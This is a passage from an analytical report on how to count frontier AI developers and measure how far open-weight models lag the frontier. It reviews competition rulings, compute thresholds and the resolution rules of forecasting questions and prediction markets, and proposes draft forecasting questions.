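OpenAI and Inflection are linked through Microsoft, which hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024. Among the five leading developers, treating Google and Anthropic as one developer raises the HHI of compute use from about 2,220 to 3,220 and lowers the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1. The count falls by only one, but the combined pair uses 45% of the five developers' total compute.

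Stricter rules for counting developers as independent soon stop being useful. OpenAI also began renting some capacity from Google in 2025, so a rule that treated competitors as one developer whenever one rented capacity from another would count all five leading developers as one. Yet these companies compete for customers and release their models on their own schedules.

Chip suppliers create the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Bresnick, four American companies (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) design nearly all the AI chips in data centres. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. A shortage of NVIDIA's chips would slow several developers at once, though Google's own chips would partly protect Google and Anthropic. This is a good reason to report the concentration of chip suppliers separately, but not to count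 NVIDIA's customers as one developer, because NVIDIA does not decide what their models do.

Competition authorities have mostly supported the loose count. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It also treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but allowed the deal. The authority applied legal tests to the links that existed at the time, and the developers' need for computing power has grown enormously since.

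The right counting rule depends on the question. The loose count of five suits questions about whether to release a model, what it will refuse to do and whether to pause training, because five organisations make those decisions separately. The strict count of four is better for asking how many developers could keep going if a rival stopped cooperating. Even for that question, counting Google and Anthropic as one developer probably goes too far, because Anthropic also rents computing capacity from Amazon and SpaceX. Losing Google's chips would slow Anthropic down and it might lose customers, but it could still train and run models.

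## Writing a forecasting question on developer counts and lags

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted the day open-weight models would reach the frontier. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) measured backward-looking lags on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through the results reached zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

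### Why the straight line failed

Dborin doubted the date from the start. Repeating the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, which barely changed over the whole period. Coding was the exception, with open-weight models going from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. Coding therefore probably accounted for much of the falling line, and the lag there had little room left to shrink.

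Extending the lag along a straight line also assumes that the last month of catching up is no harder than the first. A follower can cut its lag from ten months to nine by matching a model that has been public for most of a year, but to cut it from one month to zero, it has to match a model that the leader is only just releasing. Extended into 2027, the same line would put open-weight models ahead of every closed one, which the past lags give no reason to expect.

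Even if the trend had continued, nobody could have predicted the date to within a day. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag on the Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for V4 Pro in April 2026, about half a month per month. At that rate, changing the threshold by one month moves the date by about two months.

Raschka measured the 93-day lag on version 1 of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, while Dborin used the Intelligence Index, so the figure doesn't directly test the prediction. Raschka chose the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes old and new models hard to compare. Kimi K3 was 48 days behind on the Intelligence Index and 95 days behind on the Progress Index, counting from the day Moonshot released its weights. If the same 47-day difference applied to Kimi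 K3.1 Pro, its lag on 3 December would have been about 46 days on the Intelligence Index, and the line's error would have been half as large.

### Questions that forecasters have answered

Forecasting sites try to avoid such mismatches by publishing resolution rules, which specify in advance what evidence will decide the answer. In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by...* (2024) invited forecasts on whether a Chinese model would "rank in the top 3 overall" on Arena's leaderboard. The 88 forecasters gave this a 30% chance. It happened on 23 January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 ranked third.

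RAND's rules carefully defined a Chinese organisation as one that had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least 50% under mainland ownership or control. But the rules did not mention style control, Arena's adjustment for how answers look. With that adjustment, R1 shared first place the next day, so the answer to a question about first place could have depended on whether style control was applied.

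Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI...* (2025) set a harder test for the end of March 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave yes a 26% chance, and the answer was no. The two forecasts were similar but had opposite outcomes. Neither outcome shows that the forecasters were wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

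Other questions concern which company leads. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first...* (2024) opened when OpenAI was first on Arena and resolved in favour of Google on 14 November 2025. The crowd's final forecast for Google was 93%, but this is less impressive because forecasters could keep updating as the date approached. Arena also changed its website halfway through, so the organisers had to announce which of the new tables they would use.

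Arena's style control setting caused confusion in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. People had traded $7.5 million on Polymarket, a prediction market, over which company would have the best model at the end of the month. Under the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the company with the highest Arena score "with the style control off" would win.

The research centre CSET reported that GPT-5 ranked first in every category on Arena. But in an online discussion of *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, one commenter said that the ranking used for the betting market put Google's Gemini 2.5 ahead, while another thought GPT-5 led there too. Raab (2025) reported that a day trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5 after noticing that people were misreading a ranking site. For December, Polymarket offered a version of the market with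 style control on, which resolved in favour of Google, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*.

Both markets would break a tie by alphabetical order of company name, so Anthropic would beat Google. Good Judgment Open breaks ties by the higher score and then by the larger number of votes, which, unlike alphabetical order, are related to the models.

Kalshi, another prediction market, lets traders bet on which company will lead the benchmark LiveBench's coding average on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders in August put Anthropic's chance at almost 60%, while a panel of eight experts gave a median of 35% for Anthropic and 37% for OpenAI. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. If one of those companies wins, all nine existing contracts become worthless.

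One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place with a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the original Kimi K3 was ninth. If Abacus.AI took first place, the contract would treat it as an unlisted winner, and people who had bet on Moonshot would get nothing even though Moonshot had trained the underlying model.

The leader on a single day is a poor measure of concentration, because the same two companies can trade first place every month. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model...* (2026) is more useful because it concerns how long a lead lasts. It resolves yes if an open-weight model is first on a major combined leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with ties counting as half-days. FutureSearch gave this a 13% chance and gave an open-weight model a 35% to 45% chance of reaching first place at all, which implies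 roughly a one-in-three chance of then staying there long enough.

That forecast relied partly on a nine-point gap on the Intelligence Index, which Kimi K3 soon cut to three. FutureSearch also makes a small arithmetic error by treating 91 days as enough. A quarter of 365 is 91.25, so a model that held first place for exactly 91 days would miss the stated threshold.

A question can also fail because its evidence disappears. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained...* (2024) used the 10^26 FLOP threshold and a deadline of the end of 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump took office that day and revoked the Biden order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 was well above the threshold by mid-2025, so a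 question that relied on Epoch AI instead of the government would have resolved yes.

### Within 90 days of the frontier

Suppose that a forecasting site had asked: "Will the best open-weight model be within 90 days of the frontier on 3 December 2026?" Raschka's data support three readings:

| Reading | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag when Moonshot released its weights | 64 days | Yes |
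| Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December | 93 days | No |
| Time until an open-weight model reaches Claude Fable 5.2's score | Not yet known | Open until 3 March 2027 |

The second reading is the ordinary meaning of "on 3 December", but its answer changes easily. It would have been yes on 30 November, when the lag was exactly 90 days, and no on 1 December, only because a day had passed. It could also have been yes on the Intelligence Index, if the rough estimate of 46 days is right. Asking for the number of days would have been better than a yes-or-no question, because a forecaster who said 85 would then get credit for being close.

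### Between one and five developers above 10^26 FLOP

"How many developers have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP?" looks simpler, but the answer depends on what to do about undisclosed compute. The table uses Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 and its estimates from 2026:

| Rule for undisclosed compute | Developers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Only "high-precision" estimates on the 2025 list | xAI | 1 |
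| Any estimate on the 2025 list | xAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| Any estimate Epoch AI still published in June 2026 | xAI, OpenAI | 2 |
| Any estimate from either date | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI | 3 |
| Judgement based on available chips | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Up to 5 |

The last row relies on a rough calculation. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used the least computing power of the five in December 2025, equivalent to 620,000 H100 chips. If each chip ran at 30% of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, together they would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations a day and could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just over six days. The other four could do it faster, so all five had enough computing power for such a run, but this doesn't prove that each had completed one.

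RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model...* (2025) has detailed rules for the next threshold, 10^27 FLOP. A developer's own statement takes priority, followed by Epoch AI's estimate, however uncertain. If neither is available at a model's release, the organisers wait for Epoch AI's estimate. They turn to other experts if Epoch AI stops producing estimates, but the rules don't cover a model that Epoch AI never estimates while it continues to estimate others. This is a serious omission because most of the newest leading models have no estimate. Applying RAND's approach to 10^26 FLOP with the June 2026 data gives two developers, xAI and OpenAI.

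A strict rule on independence would count Google and Anthropic as one developer, which would change only the last row, from five to four. An actual takeover could change the other rows. If one company bought both xAI and OpenAI, a count of owners based on the June 2026 estimates would fall to one, while a count of the organisations that did the training would stay at two.

Taken literally, "trained" includes models that no outsider has heard of, so nobody could verify the answer. "Released" solves that problem but omits models available only to selected partners, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026. The title of RAND's question refers to training a model before June 2027, but its rules also require publication before then, so a model that finished training in March 2027 and was published in July would not count.

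### A checklist for question writers

These cases suggest six things to settle before asking for a forecast:

- Choose the unit. Decide whether to count models, developers or owners, and who gets the credit when one company adapts another's model.
- Name the scale, its version, any settings, and the day on which someone will save a copy of the data. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* has a prediction that a Chinese developer will overtake on "a major leaderboard". Kimi K3 led Arena's WebDev ranking in July 2026, which may or may not be enough.
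- Fix the start date. For an open-weight model, choose between the announcement and the release of the weights, which were 11 days apart for Kimi K3. Then decide whether the lag stops on release day or keeps growing until the question's deadline.
- Decide whether internal, partner-only and withdrawn models count. On 20 June 2026, Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5, so the best model on Epoch AI's index and the best one available were different.
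- Choose between a fixed and a relative threshold. Metaculus also lists a question on the difference in FLOP between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries in 2030. That difference would grow with the size of training runs even if neither side gained on the other, while a ratio would stay the same.
- Say how to treat error bars and ties. On Epoch AI's 2025 list, Claude Opus 4 would pass a 10^26 test based on the central estimate and fail one that required the whole range to be above the line.

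The rules also need a fallback in case the publisher rescales the index or stops updating it. Annulling the question is usually fairer than switching to another index, because the choice of index alone can change a lag by months.

### A draft question on counts

Since so few developers disclose their compute, a count based on capability has a better chance of resolving cleanly:

> On 30 June 2027, how many developers will have a model within seven points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index?

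Seven points is about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate. The resolver would use the central scores that Epoch AI had posted as of noon UTC that day and ignore later revisions. Only models that the general public could use or download at some point in May 2027 would count, which gives Epoch AI at least a month to test them. The resolver would credit an adapted model to the organisation that trained the original. Two developers would count as one if the same company owned more than half of each. If Epoch AI had not updated the index since April, the organisers would annul the question.

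With Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the answer would have been at least six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Meta was just outside, 7.3 points behind the leader. If the leader had scored one point higher, Alibaba and xAI would also have been excluded, so forecasters should give a probability for each possible count. A second version with a five-point cut-off would help show how tightly the developers were bunched, since only Anthropic and OpenAI were that close in September.

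Even a good forecast on this question would not show how many customers each developer could serve or whether the followers depended on the leader's outputs or chips. A developer with a much stronger private model would be measured only by its public one. Because the index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, six developers could be close together on general ability while only one or two had the most dangerous skills.

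### A draft question on lags

For lags, an average over several months avoids the choice between release day and deadline:

> How many days, on average, will the best open-weight model lag behind the closed frontier from 1 April to 30 June 2027?

For each of the 91 days, the resolver would take the highest-scoring open-weight model whose weights were already public and find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag would be the time from that first day to the day being scored, or zero if no closed model had reached that score. All scores would come from a copy of version 1 of the Progress Index saved on 31 July 2027, and the organisers would annul the question if Artificial Analysis had withdrawn that version.

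In Raschka's results, the average lag can differ greatly depending on whether it is taken over release days or over every day in the period. The release-day lags of Kimi K3 (95 days) and K3.1 Pro (64 days) average 80 days. But if no open-weight model beat K3 on that index before K3.1 Pro came out, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November. The daily average from 27 July to 3 December would then be 129 days.

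The daily average better reflects what someone relying on open-weight models would have experienced. It is still sensitive to near-ties, so forecasters should give a range of days, and the organisers could publish a second result that treats scores within two points as equal.

The question also leaves out the time a leader used its model in-house, which could add months to the lag, and doesn't measure how long followers will need to reach the current frontier. A single index can hide differences between fields. Dborin, for example, found that open-weight models caught up in coding while falling further behind elsewhere. Asking the same question separately for coding, mathematics and cybersecurity would show such differences, provided that each field had a scale stable enough to last until the deadline.
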